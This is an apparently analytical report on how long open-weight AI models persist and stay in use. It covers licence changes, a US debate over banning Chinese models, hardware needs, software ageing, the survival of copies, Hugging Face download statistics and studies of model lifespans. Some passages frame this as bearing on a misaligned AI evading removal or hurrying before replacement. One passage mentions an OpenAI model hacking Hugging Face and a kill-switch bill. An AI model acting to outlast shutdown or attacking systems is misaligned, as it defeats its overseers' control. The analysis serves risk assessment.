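Publishers can leave the weights online and change the terms of use. On 30 July 2025, for example, Civitai stopped offering Stability AI's main models in its image generator, which runs models on Civitai's own machines. According to a copy of Civitai's notice, the change also applied to 563 derivatives, and the site would remove fewer than 6,000 adult-rated images made with the models. The derivatives remained available for download.

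New terms from a publisher mostly affect commercial services. A company with customers, a legal department and a public address has good reason to follow them, but an anonymous user with a copy on a laptop has much less to fear, because the publisher would first have to find out about the violation.

New restrictions matter more for future models than for past ones. A developer that released version 3 under a permissive licence such as MIT can put stricter terms on version 4, but people can keep using version 3 under the old licence. The House Homeland Security Committee mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Such a restriction could keep new weights from becoming public, but it would not remove copies already on foreign machines.

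### The US debate about a ban

A national ban would threaten more people than a licence, since a government can fine or prosecute them. The Trump administration considered restrictions on Chinese open-weight models in the summer of 2026. The idea was not new. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), officials had considered four measures in 2025:

- adding several Chinese AI labs to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist
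- publishing a security warning about the labs
- allowing US companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- using supply-chain rules against the models

Other officials, worried about stifling innovation, stopped all four. In June 2026 an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

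Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July revived the idea. The model rivalled the best American ones, and anyone could download it. Senior officials spent weeks discussing sanctions, the trade blacklist and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. After an outcry from technology companies, the administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting.

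By 24 July the White House was defending open weights in general while accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable by training on Fable's outputs, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In August, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House's framework, which covers testing by developers that cooperate voluntarily, left out open models. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

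The case for restrictions rested mainly on cybersecurity. The House Homeland Security Committee's report cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The report also describes break-ins at several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

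Opponents argued that a ban would hurt the American companies that relied on these models and would protect developers of closed models from competition. Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google, signed an open letter against "premature restrictions", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune on 23 July that he did not support a ban. Anthropic didn't sign the letter, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban. The New York Times nevertheless reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals.

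The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, dismissed the letter as content-free and argued that nothing can make an advanced open-weight model safe, because anyone can remove its restrictions. He also agreed with Amodei that banning Chinese models in America would not address the worst risks, since attackers abroad would still have them. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposed a middle course, requiring every model, open or closed, to pass safety tests before its developer could sell it in the United States.

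### How far a ban could reach

An outright ban on downloadable models would be nearly impossible to enforce, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. A file on a private computer gives off no signal that an inspector could detect. The House Homeland Security Committee adds that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The committee says such models are much harder to find than a radio on a tower, like the Chinese telecoms equipment that Congress paid $5 billion to replace.

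Zhipu is already on the Entity List, but this blacklisting has not kept its weights from the public. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has called its latest model the most cyber-capable open-weight release so far. A listing can still make American companies nervous about dealing with a developer, and Axios' source expected one to cut off US access to the developer's models unless the user had a licence.

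Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls on published weights can work only at the right chokepoints. The Biden administration's January 2025 export rule covered the weights of certain closed models but excluded public ones, according to the forum essay *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Cloud companies are the obvious chokepoint for very large models because few others have the machines to run them. A ban on hosting Kimi K3 could therefore end most of its use in the United States, even if thousands of Americans kept the file. A hosting ban would have little effect on a model that runs on a laptop.

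Government purchasing rules could also limit the use of open-weight models, and this is where Congress has gone furthest. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes two proposals that had not become law by mid-October. A House bill would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models by ten named developers, as well as models that others have substantially derived from them by fine-tuning, compression, merging or training on their outputs. Covering derivatives would close an obvious loophole, but officials would still need a way to recognise a derivative whose seller didn't disclose its origin.

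In November, officials were considering a milder measure that would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage use of the models without imposing new restrictions (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026).

An off switch for open weights is hard to write into law. After an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two members of Congress introduced a separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that it would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models. thezvi reads the bill as requiring large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running or cut off its customers, with fines of around $20 million a day. The bill applies only to models that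 a company hosts, so open-weight models are exempt. OpenAI could comply, since it had already shut down the model behind the hack, but the publisher of an open-weight model could not stop the model from running on other people's services.

### When a host stops serving a model

Many people use open-weight models through companies that run them on their own servers. For these users, the host decides how long a model stays available, as the developer does with a closed model. Keeping a model available costs money, which gives hosts the same reason as Anthropic to drop unpopular ones.

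Civitai's notice about Stability AI's models set a date of this kind. After 30 July, people who had been generating images with one of the 563 derivatives on the site could switch to another model there, find another host, or download the weights and run them at home. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, its users could switch to a different model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, but they could not find another host for Fable 5 or download its weights. Greenberg Traurig advised them to find every program that called the model and to disable or reroute each one.

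Moving to another host is easy only if another host offers the model. The page for *webui/stable-diffusion-2-1*, one of the unofficial copies on Hugging Face, has a note saying that no company in the site's network of hosts currently runs it. Users can ask for one of those companies to host it or run it on their own hardware.

Running a model oneself takes more effort than many teams expect. Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,411 developers in 2026 about the obstacles to using open models. The top obstacles were high computing costs (27%), maintenance and updates (24%), and the complexity of deployment (23%). Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Developers who had given up on open models mostly blamed operational problems. So when a host drops a model, some of its users will probably move to whatever the host offers next, even though they are free to keep the old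 one.

### How much memory a model needs

Whether someone can take over from a host depends mostly on the model's size. A computer has to hold the weights in memory to run a model at a useful speed, and the space they need is simple to calculate:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes. Quantisation rounds each weight so that it needs fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same model takes 4 gigabytes, usually with a modest loss of quality.

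| Parameters | Example | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Llama 3.1 8B | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 27 billion | Qwen3.8-27B | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| 501 billion | Reflection AI's Beam | 1,002 GB | 501 GB | 251 GB |
| 1 trillion | about the size of Kimi K2 Thinking | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |
| 2.8 trillion | Kimi K3 | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

These figures cover the weights alone. The program also needs memory for the text it is processing, and the amount grows with the length of the text and the number of users.

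At 4 bits, the 8-billion-parameter model fits on an ordinary laptop and the 27-billion one on a good gaming computer. A trillion-parameter model needs at least seven data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and Kimi K3 needs at least eighteen. Storage is a much smaller problem, because a two-terabyte hard drive can hold Kimi K3 at 4 bits. An individual can therefore easily preserve a model that only a company can run properly.

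Someone whose computer has too little memory can leave the weights on a drive and read them in as needed, but this is very slow. Many large models use only part of their weights for each token, which reduces the amount to read. Beam, an American model released in October 2026, uses 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters at a time, according to Zhou. At 4 bits, that is 11.5 gigabytes per token. If the computer has to read all of it from a drive at 5 gigabytes per second, each token takes 2.3 seconds and a 500-token answer takes about 19 minutes. That would be fast enough for a historian with a few questions for an old model, but too slow for almost any practical work.

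Small models are therefore far easier to keep running, but they are weaker. In September 2026, Mozilla used a standard index of capability to compare the best open models for each class of hardware. The best model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best for a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. The models that are hardest to remove are thus not the most capable ones, which matters for the risk from a misaligned AI. The gap could narrow as cheaper memory makes old large models affordable to run, though newer models will also have improved by then.

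### Ageing software and hardware

A weights file is useless without software that can read it. A model usually comes as a folder, with one file that holds the weights and smaller ones that describe the order of the calculations, how to split text into tokens or prepare an image, and which parts of a software library should do each step. Libraries change every few months, so an instruction that worked when the model came out may later fail.

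The official folder for the base version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 gives some idea of how soon upkeep begins. It was 36.3 gigabytes and had gone through 13 sets of changes by four contributors, according to Hugging Face's *stabilityai/stable-diffusion-2-1-base*. One change, according to Protect AI's record, updated a component's name in the folder from "CLIPFeatureExtractor" to "CLIPImageProcessor" because the library had renamed it. Another dealt with a new way of selecting the 16-bit version of the weights. Contributors made both repairs within roughly a year of the model's release, and neither changed the model itself.

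They also added a copy of the weights in safetensors, a newer file format. Many older files use a format that can hide commands that run when a program opens the file, so a stranger's copy of a model might install a virus. A safetensors file contains only the numbers and their labels. A short script can convert a model, and this has to be done only once, but somebody must do it while software that reads the old format still works.

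A library may eventually stop supporting an old architecture, the arrangement of calculations that a model uses. One remedy is to keep the last version of the library that supported it, and everything that version needs, in a container, which is a sealed package of software that runs the same way on different machines. The other is to rewrite the calculations for current software. This is feasible because the program behind a language model is fairly short, and one rewrite works for every model with the same architecture, such as Llama 3.1 8B and its many derivatives. A model with an unusual design depends on the few people who know that design to do the rewrite.

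The software inside a container receives no security updates, so attackers can use security holes that newer versions have fixed. An owner can deal with this by keeping the machine off the internet, which is fine for research but rules out most commercial services. A business that wants to offer an old model to the public will have to pay someone to keep the software that runs it up to date.

Chips age in a similar way. The manufacturer stops writing drivers, the programs that let an operating system use a chip, and new versions of the libraries then no longer work on it. The old machine keeps running with its old software until a part fails. The owner can then move the model to a newer chip, since multiplication and addition are the same on any chip, though the results may differ very slightly because chips round numbers differently. If a model's weights are in a format that only one kind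 of chip handles well, someone can convert them to a common format that takes more memory. A small model can even run on an ordinary processor without a graphics chip, so it doesn't depend on any particular manufacturer.

Somebody willing to spend some time can fix all of these problems, but they make a model gradually harder to run after its users leave. The first person to revive it after ten years would have to do all the overdue maintenance at once.

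### Models that nobody copies

Every re-upload described above began with someone who already had the files and thought they were worth saving, but many models have no such person. Downloads are heavily concentrated on a few models, and a student's fine-tuned version of Llama may exist only on its author's Hugging Face page. If the author closes the account, the model is lost. Such a loss leaves no dispute or news report, so the well-known cases make survival look more common than it is.

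As a rough illustration, suppose that each copy of a model has a 10% chance of being lost in any year, independently of the others. A model with one copy has about a 35% chance of surviving for ten years. With five copies that nobody replaces, the chance that at least one survives is 88%, and with twenty it is above 99.9%. If people replace lost copies every year to keep the total at five, the chance of losing the model within ten years is about 1 in 10,000. At other rates too, the first few copies make the most difference, and continued interest matters more than a large number of copies at the start.

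Copies of a model are often not independent. All four Stable Diffusion 2 copies in the volunteer's script were on Hugging Face. A bankruptcy, a court order or a change of policy there could remove them together, just as Civitai's new rule removed a class of models all at once. Copies on private drives in different countries give much better protection, though outsiders can't tell how many there are.

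A copy can also survive without the information that makes it useful. The webui copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1 has no model card, the page where a publisher normally describes a model's training, limits and use. Someone who downloads a stranger's copy can check that it is the original if the publisher or an early user recorded a checksum, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters it. Without one, a later researcher may not be sure which model they have.

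### Which models are practically permanent

Llama 3.1 8B and Stable Diffusion 1.5 are as close to permanent as software gets. They are small enough to run on home computers, many people have copies, and many derivatives and other programs depend on the same code. A publisher, a hosting site or a single government could make them harder to find, but no one could remove every copy. Popular models of up to about 30 billion parameters are in a similar position.

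The largest models can fall out of use even if their weights survive. Copies of Kimi K3's weights will probably outlast the company that made it, but running them takes more than a terabyte of fast memory, which for now means a data centre. A few cloud companies could end most of its use by replacing it with a newer model, and a government could order them to stop offering it.

The many thousands of derivatives and minor releases that hardly anyone downloads are the most likely to disappear. A publisher may be able to delete one of these for good, as a developer can with a closed model, and some will be lost because an account or a website closes. But the publisher can't be certain the model is gone, since a single forgotten download is enough to restore it.

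## What download counts show about old models

Hugging Face downloads are the most complete public record of demand for open-weight models, and at first sight they suggest much stronger demand for old models than for new ones. Hugging Face's *State of Open Models: Summer 2026 Observations* covers January to July 2026. None of the 25 most downloaded repositories (the folders in which publishers share a model's files) in that period came out in 2026, and 13 dated from 2022. One small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads.

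Some of these models may be older than their recorded creation dates suggest. Hugging Face recorded no creation dates before 2022, as Longpre, Akiki and colleagues explain in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), although people had been sharing models there since 2019.

An AI that could expect to be in demand for four years or more would have little reason to hurry. But automated software makes many of the download requests, and many of the models it requests can't plan.

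### What counts as a download

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site measures downloads by counting requests for certain files, usually config.json, a short file that describes the model's architecture. Counting every file would exaggerate the total, because a repository can contain dozens. The site counts both GET requests, which fetch the file, and HEAD requests, which fetch only details such as its size. Programs often send a HEAD request to check whether their saved copy is up to date, so a program can add a download every time it starts without fetching any weights.

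The standard figures also count repeat downloads by the same user. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* states that they are "not deduplicated by user" and lists counts of unique downloaders as a paid extra.

Software testing adds many more requests. Developers often set up a program to test itself after every change, on a fresh machine that keeps nothing from the previous test. Longpre and colleagues cite vLLM, a popular program for running language models, whose tests automatically download OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses. A project that ran such a test 50 times a day would add over 18,000 downloads a year, whereas a hospital that ran a model offline for five years would add only one download in that time.

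A model's download count misses other kinds of use. Lambert and Brand (2026) point out in *The ATOM Report* that people also get models from other sites, such as ModelScope, and that cloud companies may keep their own copies for customers. Many people also download repackaged versions, which count towards the repackager's page instead of the original. According to Longpre and colleagues, three groups that mostly repackage models accounted for over 22% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025.

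The post *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* assumes that the most downloaded models are the ones people use in practice. That assumption is reasonable for comparing two new models of similar size, which people probably test and run in similar ways. It is much less reasonable for comparing an old model that many programs load automatically with a new one that a few companies run for millions of customers.

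### Downloads and attention

The top 1.5% of repositories receive 99.2% of downloads, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 that summarises the summer report. Among models of known size, those with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%.

Hugging Face users can also "like" a model, and likes go mostly to new releases. Hugging Face published its fall report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), on 30 November. According to a summary on 凤凰网, another Chinese news site (*Hugging Face最新报告*, 2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B gained more than 13,000 likes in its first month, the fastest rise in Hugging Face's history. Most of the most-liked open models on Hugging Face are Chinese.

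The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) describes the difference between likes and downloads as a divide between attention and adoption. Likes favour new models because people like a model when its release excites them and rarely remove the like later. Downloads favour models that many programs load repeatedly. Neither number measures how many people are using a model today.

### How much the counting method matters

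Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal records to count at most one download per user per day. They excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which left 851,000 models. By this count, the whole site had 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. The 1.55 billion downloads of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 in seven months of 2026 would be 70% of that five-year total. The periods differ, but most of the mismatch is probably because the 2026 figure includes repeated requests.

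Even after this correction, models from before 2023 had a disproportionate number of downloads. Longpre and colleagues attribute this to outdated software that keeps loading models without meaningfully using them. For many of their results, they therefore count a download only if the repository was less than a year old at the time. They argue that a better or more efficient model usually appears within a year.

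This filter makes sense for a study of which developers are gaining ground, but it can't show how long models stay in use. It counts a three-year-old model's downloads as zero, whether they come from a forgotten script or a thousand hospitals. The raw counts probably overstate demand for old models, and the filtered counts exclude that demand by design.

The filter also depends on the age of the repository, which may differ from the age of the model. Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022, but the copy that replaced Runway's deleted page dates from 2024. In the filtered ranking for August 2024 to August 2025, "stable-diffusion-v1-5" came second with 2.4% of downloads, behind DeepSeek-R1 with 2.8%. The filter treated a model nearly three years old as new because its page was new. As a result, the ranking shows an old model staying popular even when each user counts only once a day.

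Counts of Meta's Llama models also vary widely. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) found in *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads* that people had downloaded Llama 3.1 and 3.2 more than 500 million times in 2025, though both came out in 2024. They stopped counting each model a year after its release, so their figure leaves out most of the autumn. Lambert and Brand counted only 323.7 million downloads for all Llama models from November 2023 to the start of September 2025. They excluded unexplained spikes in daily downloads from their data up to July 2025, which may account for much of the gap. Both counts show that demand for these models lasted into their second calendar year.

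The figures for Qwen are also hard to reconcile. Alibaba told Fortune in August 2026 that its models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, an average of 500 million a month. Lambert and Brand counted 153.6 million in February. Growth may explain part of the difference, but only very fast growth could explain all of it.

Hugging Face's own totals aren't always consistent either. Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads in August 2025, about 45% of those on the site. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that about half of its models had fewer than 200. In its summer report, 85.6% had fewer than 200, which leaves about 426,000 with at least 200. New uploads could lower the share of models with at least 200 downloads but not their number. Deletions might account for some of the drop, but a fall by half suggests that the company changed its method or revised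 old counts.

In July 2026, users reported in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* that the all-time download totals of several Hugging Face models had fallen from one day to the next. A total that only adds up downloads can't fall. One reply said that a correction or a change in filtering might be the cause, though outsiders couldn't tell, and advised people to treat the drops as revisions. Anyone who compares totals from different months may therefore mistake a change in counting for a change in demand.

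### Component models and general models

Many of the most downloaded models are components, which do one narrow job inside a larger program. The most common kinds are embedding, classification and speech models.

An embedding model turns a piece of text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 always produces a list of 384 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, so a search program can compare the list for a question with those for a million documents and return the closest matches. OpenAI's CLIP produces comparable lists for images and text, which lets a program find photographs that fit a description.

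A classification model picks a label from a fixed set, for example marking a social media post as positive, negative or neutral. A speech model, such as OpenAI's Whisper, typically converts a recording into text.

General models, such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek's models, generate text in response to almost any instruction. With the right software, they can work as agents that break a goal into steps, use tools and decide what to do next based on the results. Concerns about a misaligned AI with long-term plans apply to these models. An embedding model only produces its list of numbers. It has no memory of earlier requests and cannot take actions, so replacing it puts it under no pressure to act quickly.

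The table shows examples from Hugging Face's May 2026 listing and, for comparison, Qwen3.8-27B from its *Models* page in October. The download figures on these pages cover the previous 30 days.

| Model | What it does | Parameters | Likes | Downloads in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | text embedding | 22.7 million | 4,790 | 260 million |
| paraphrase-multilingual-MiniLM-L12-v2 | text embedding | 0.1 billion | 1,230 | 48 million |
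| clip-vit-large-patch14 (CLIP) | matching images with text | 0.4 billion | 2,010 | 33 million |
| twitter-xlm-roberta-base-sentiment | classifying posts by sentiment | not listed | 262 | 1.67 million |
| Qwen3.8-27B | general | 28 billion | 18,600 | 7.52 million |

Qwen3.8-27B has nearly four times as many likes as all-MiniLM-L6-v2 but about a thirty-fifth of its downloads. The sentiment classifier has fewer downloads than Qwen, so being a component doesn't guarantee many downloads.

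Component models stay in use for practical reasons. At 16 bits per parameter, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 takes up 45 megabytes and runs quickly on an ordinary processor. It is also awkward to replace. If a company has used it to index 10 million documents, switching to a better embedding model means processing all of them again, because the lists of numbers that different models produce aren't comparable. The company has little reason to do that if searches already work well enough.

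A general model is usually easier to replace. It takes in text and produces text, so a developer can often switch to another by changing the model name in the program and adjusting a few instructions. A better model may noticeably improve the results immediately. Some businesses still keep an old general model because they have tested it thoroughly or fine-tuned it, but most have less to lose by switching than the company with 10 million documents.

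### Which kind supplies the old models

The 13 repositories dated 2022 in the summer ranking all predate the current line of open general models, which began with LLaMA in February 2023. A few could be older text generators such as GPT-2, which continues a passage of text but was not trained to follow instructions. The rest must be components or other specialised models.

The comparison is a little unfair to general models, because there were hardly any to download in 2022. Longpre and colleagues found that embedding and classification models accounted for about 75% of downloads before late 2022. A list of models that have lasted four years will consist mostly of the kinds that were common then. Llama 2, released in July 2023, won't be four years old until 2027, so it's too early to tell whether general models will last as long.

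Lambert and Brand are a better source for checking whether general models from 2023 and 2024 still attract downloads, because they track about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT and leave out embedding models. The table gives the most downloaded model in each of their size classes as of 23 May 2026, with a simple monthly average since release.

| Parameters | Most downloaded model | Released | Total downloads | Average per month |
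|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | April 2025 | 108 million | 8.4 million |
| 1 to 5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | October 2025 | 206.8 million | 29 million |
| 7 to 9 billion | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | July 2024 | 152.4 million | 6.9 million |
| 10 to 50 billion | gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 68.3 million | 7.1 million |
| 50 to 100 billion | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | July 2024 | 21.6 million | 1.0 million |
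| 100 to 250 billion | gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 37.8 million | 3.9 million |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 24.8 million | 1.5 million |

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was downloaded fewer times in 22 months than all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was in the 30 days before the May listing. Still, two of the seven leaders were almost two years old. The oldest model in the top ten for the 7-to-9-billion-parameter class was a version of Llama 2, which had 31.2 million downloads nearly three years after its release.

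All-time download totals include every download since a model's release, so they can't show whether people still want it. Llama 2 could still be in the top ten even if everyone had stopped downloading it in 2024.

### Popularity long after release

Lambert and Brand conclude that their data suggest "the relative popularity, even long after release, of US-based models". They base this on a measure they call the Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM:

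RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) ÷ C₁₀(b, t)

Here D(m, t) is the total number of downloads of model m in the first t days after its release. C₁₀(b, t) is the total at the same age for the tenth most downloaded model in m's size class, b. A score of 2 means the model had twice as many downloads as the tenth-placed model at that age.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 19.19 after 7 days and 20.31 after 180 days, so it kept its early lead. The Chinese model MiniMax M2.1 fell from 4.16 at 7 days to 0.78 at 90 days. The scores fairly compare models of similar size at the same age, but for recent models they stop at 180 days. Describing that as "long after release" is an overstatement, since OpenAI and Anthropic keep even their shortest-lived general models in service for about twice as long.

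A model's score can also fall without a collapse in demand. DeepSeek OCR, a small model that reads text from images, fell from 12.68 at 7 days to 2.30 at 180 days. It had 4.3 million downloads in its first 30 days, 5.1 million in its second month, 3.4 million in its third and about 2.9 million a month after that, for a total of 21.4 million at 180 days. Its score fell mainly because the tenth-placed model had caught up. In months four to six, DeepSeek OCR still averaged more than half the downloads of its best month.

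The same subtraction gives better evidence about older general models. Lambert and Brand's total for Llama rose from 323.7 million in September 2025 to 476.0 million in March 2026, or about 25 million downloads a month. Llama 4, the last major release in the family, came out in April 2025, and the popular 3.1 and 3.2 models were about a year old when this period began. According to Fortune, Meta's models had 227 million downloads in 2026 by the time of the summer report. People or automated systems were still downloading general models well into the models' second year.

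It is harder to tell what was requesting the downloads. Lambert and Brand also looked at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. Meta's share of the text processed by open models there peaked at 37.4% in January 2025 and was zero by August. The data include only the ten most used open models each month, so Meta's Llama models may have kept some users, but they had dropped off the list while their downloads continued.

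Some of those downloads probably came from people running Llama on their own machines, whose use OpenRouter wouldn't record. Others came from tests and scripts. OpenRouter's customers can also change models easily, so they may abandon old ones faster than most people do. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data because it covered too limited a range of models and users. Download counts probably make old models look more popular than they are, while OpenRouter's data probably makes them look less popular.

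### What this implies for models that can plan

Download counts are least informative about the models that would pose the most risk if misaligned. Longpre and colleagues found that the median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million parameters. A model that small might sort messages or search documents well, but it would plan poorly. The most capable open-weight models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and they belong to a group that accounts for about 1% of all downloads.

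That 1% understates their use, because most people use models of this size through a host. The host might download the weights once, store them on its own servers and answer millions of requests. Hugging Face's count would look much the same whether the host kept the model in service for three years or dropped it after three months.

Small general models are the best candidates for a long-lived system that can plan at least a little. Llama 3.1 8B is the clearest example, since it runs on a laptop and was downloaded over 150 million times in less than two years, though larger models are far more capable. The high download counts of four-year-old models don't show how long a model like this stays in use, because most of those downloads are of software that does a different job.

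## How long models stay in active use

Scientific papers and the traffic that companies carry reflect what people do with a model more closely than downloads do. Papers suggest that recent models stay in active use for about two years, while one company's traffic suggests that a model loses half its use in six weeks. Comparing these estimates requires an exact definition of "active use", because people rarely all stop using a model on the same day.

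### Time to peak and lifespan

Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, defines two measures that suit any regular count of use, whether of papers, users or tokens. Time to peak is the age at which a model's use is highest. Lifespan is the length of the unbroken period around that peak in which use stays at or above some fraction θ of its highest value:

ℓ(θ) = a⁺ − a⁻

Here a⁻ is the model's age when its use rises to θ times the peak, and a⁺ is its age when use falls back below that level. Unless stated otherwise, θ is one half.

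Suppose 20 papers use a model in the year of its release, 80 the year after, and 100, 60 and 30 in the next three years. Use peaks in year 2, so the time to peak is two years and the half-peak level is 50 papers. With linear interpolation between the yearly counts, use rises past 50 papers at 0.5 years and falls below 50 at 3.33 years. The lifespan is 3.33 − 0.5, or about 2.8 years.

The model in the example is still in use after its "lifespan" ends. It appears in 30 papers in year 4, more than in the year it came out. "Lifespan" here means the period when a model is used most, and a small but steady number of people can keep using it long afterwards.

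Both measures are relative to the model's own peak, so a specialised model that ten laboratories use can have the same lifespan as one that ten thousand use. This lets Trišović compare models from large and small fields, but the measures don't show how many users a model has. A very popular model at a tenth of its peak may still have more users than an obscure one ever had.

### How scientists take up and drop models

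Trišović followed 62 language models through 108,514 papers that cite them, published from 2019 to 2025. Most papers that cite a model only mention it, so she had GPT-4.1-mini read each citing sentence and the surrounding text and decide whether the researchers had used the model to produce a result. Help with writing didn't count. That left 22,504 papers. In a hand-labelled sample, the classifier wrongly counted 6% of background mentions as use and identified 58% of the real uses. The missed uses lower every curve, but they change a curve's shape only if the miss rate varies with the model's age.

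She then fitted a parabola to each model's yearly counts and read the peak and lifespan off the curve. For the invented model above, the best-fitting parabola also peaks at year 2 but gives a lifespan of just over three years, so the choice of method can change a result by several months.

Use rose and then fell for 57 of the models. The table shows how this pattern changed with the year of release. The peak ages are from Trišović, and the lifespans are calculated from the curvature of her average curve for each year. If use falls from a peak of 1 by c times the square of the number of years from the peak, it reaches one half √(0.5/c) years from the peak, and the lifespan is twice that. The lifespans are approximate because she rounds c to two decimal places and her average curves peak somewhat below 1.

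| Release year | Models | Age at peak | Approximate lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 13 | 4.0 years | 5.8 years |
| 2020 | 6 | 3.4 years | 5.0 years |
| 2021 | 6 | 2.9 years | 3.7 years |
| 2022 | 14 | 2.0 years | 2.8 years |
| 2023 | 19 | 1.5 years | 2.1 years |

Her estimates for individual models show the same trend. With each later release year, the time to peak use is 27% shorter and the lifespan 23% shorter. On the curve for 2023 models, which include Llama 2, use drops below half its peak about two and a half years after release. That is a year longer than OpenAI and Anthropic typically keep a model in service. But papers appear months after their experiments, so scientists had probably stopped using the models earlier than the curve shows.

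### Is the decline real?

A study that ends in 2025 can't observe a 2023 model for six years, and this alone could make newer models look short-lived. The short window affects all nineteen models from 2023. Each has only three yearly counts, and a parabola will pass exactly through any three points. Trišović also had to leave out models whose use had not yet peaked, but there were only three of these.

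She tested for this by keeping only models with at least four years of data, and time to peak still shortened by 18% a year. She argues that if the shortening were an artefact of the window, the figure would have fallen close to zero. This is a good argument that the shortening is real, but 18% is a third less than 27%, so the exact rate is much less certain than the direction. The lifespan for 2019 models, the oldest, is partly extrapolated, because their curve falls to half its peak almost seven years after release, slightly beyond the last year of data.

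Yearly counts also give only a rough measure of active lives that last about two years. When Trišović repeated the analysis by month, the average peak for all the models together moved from 43 months to 38.

Citations can understate how long a model stays in use, because researchers may stop citing it once it becomes a routine part of their laboratory's software. Trišović expects this to affect old, established models most. If so, the 2019 models stayed in use longer than the table shows, and lifespans have fallen more steeply since then than it suggests. Citations also leave out use by companies and private individuals.

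Trišović required at least three years of recorded use, so the sample excludes most of the models that matter now, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and all of Moonshot's Kimi models. If lifespans kept shrinking by a quarter every year, a model released in 2026 would have a lifespan of about a year. The trend may not continue, though, and it can't last long, because lifespans would become shorter than a research project.

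### Does it matter whether the weights are open?

Trišović reports that release year predicts how long a model lasts more strongly than its architecture, its size or the openness of its weights. But her comparison of open and closed models includes too few closed ones to show whether closing a model shortens its life. Of the 55 models with a measured time to peak, 53 were open, as were 47 of the 49 with a measured lifespan.

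The study is more useful as evidence about open-weight models alone. Nobody could retire these models, so scientists could have kept using them for as long as they liked. Most scientists stopped anyway, and they stopped sooner with each new generation of models.

Release year and size together explain 92% of the variation in lifespan between models. Adding model type, the kind of institution that made the model and whether it has an API explains little more. The 92% figure partly reflects the study's design, because a model's release year also determines how many years of data it can have. Among models released in the same year, those with ten times as many parameters lasted only about 0.2 years longer, and this difference shrank as Trišović added other characteristics.

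Some models are exceptions to the general decline. Trišović compared each older model's use in 2025 with its use in its peak year. Of 26 models from before 2022, nine still had at least half their peak use. RoBERTa Large, which turns text into numbers for other programs to use, was at 79% of its peak, and GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI published in 2019, was at 78%. She left a 27th model, LUKE, out of the ranking because its use was highest in 2025, five years after its release.

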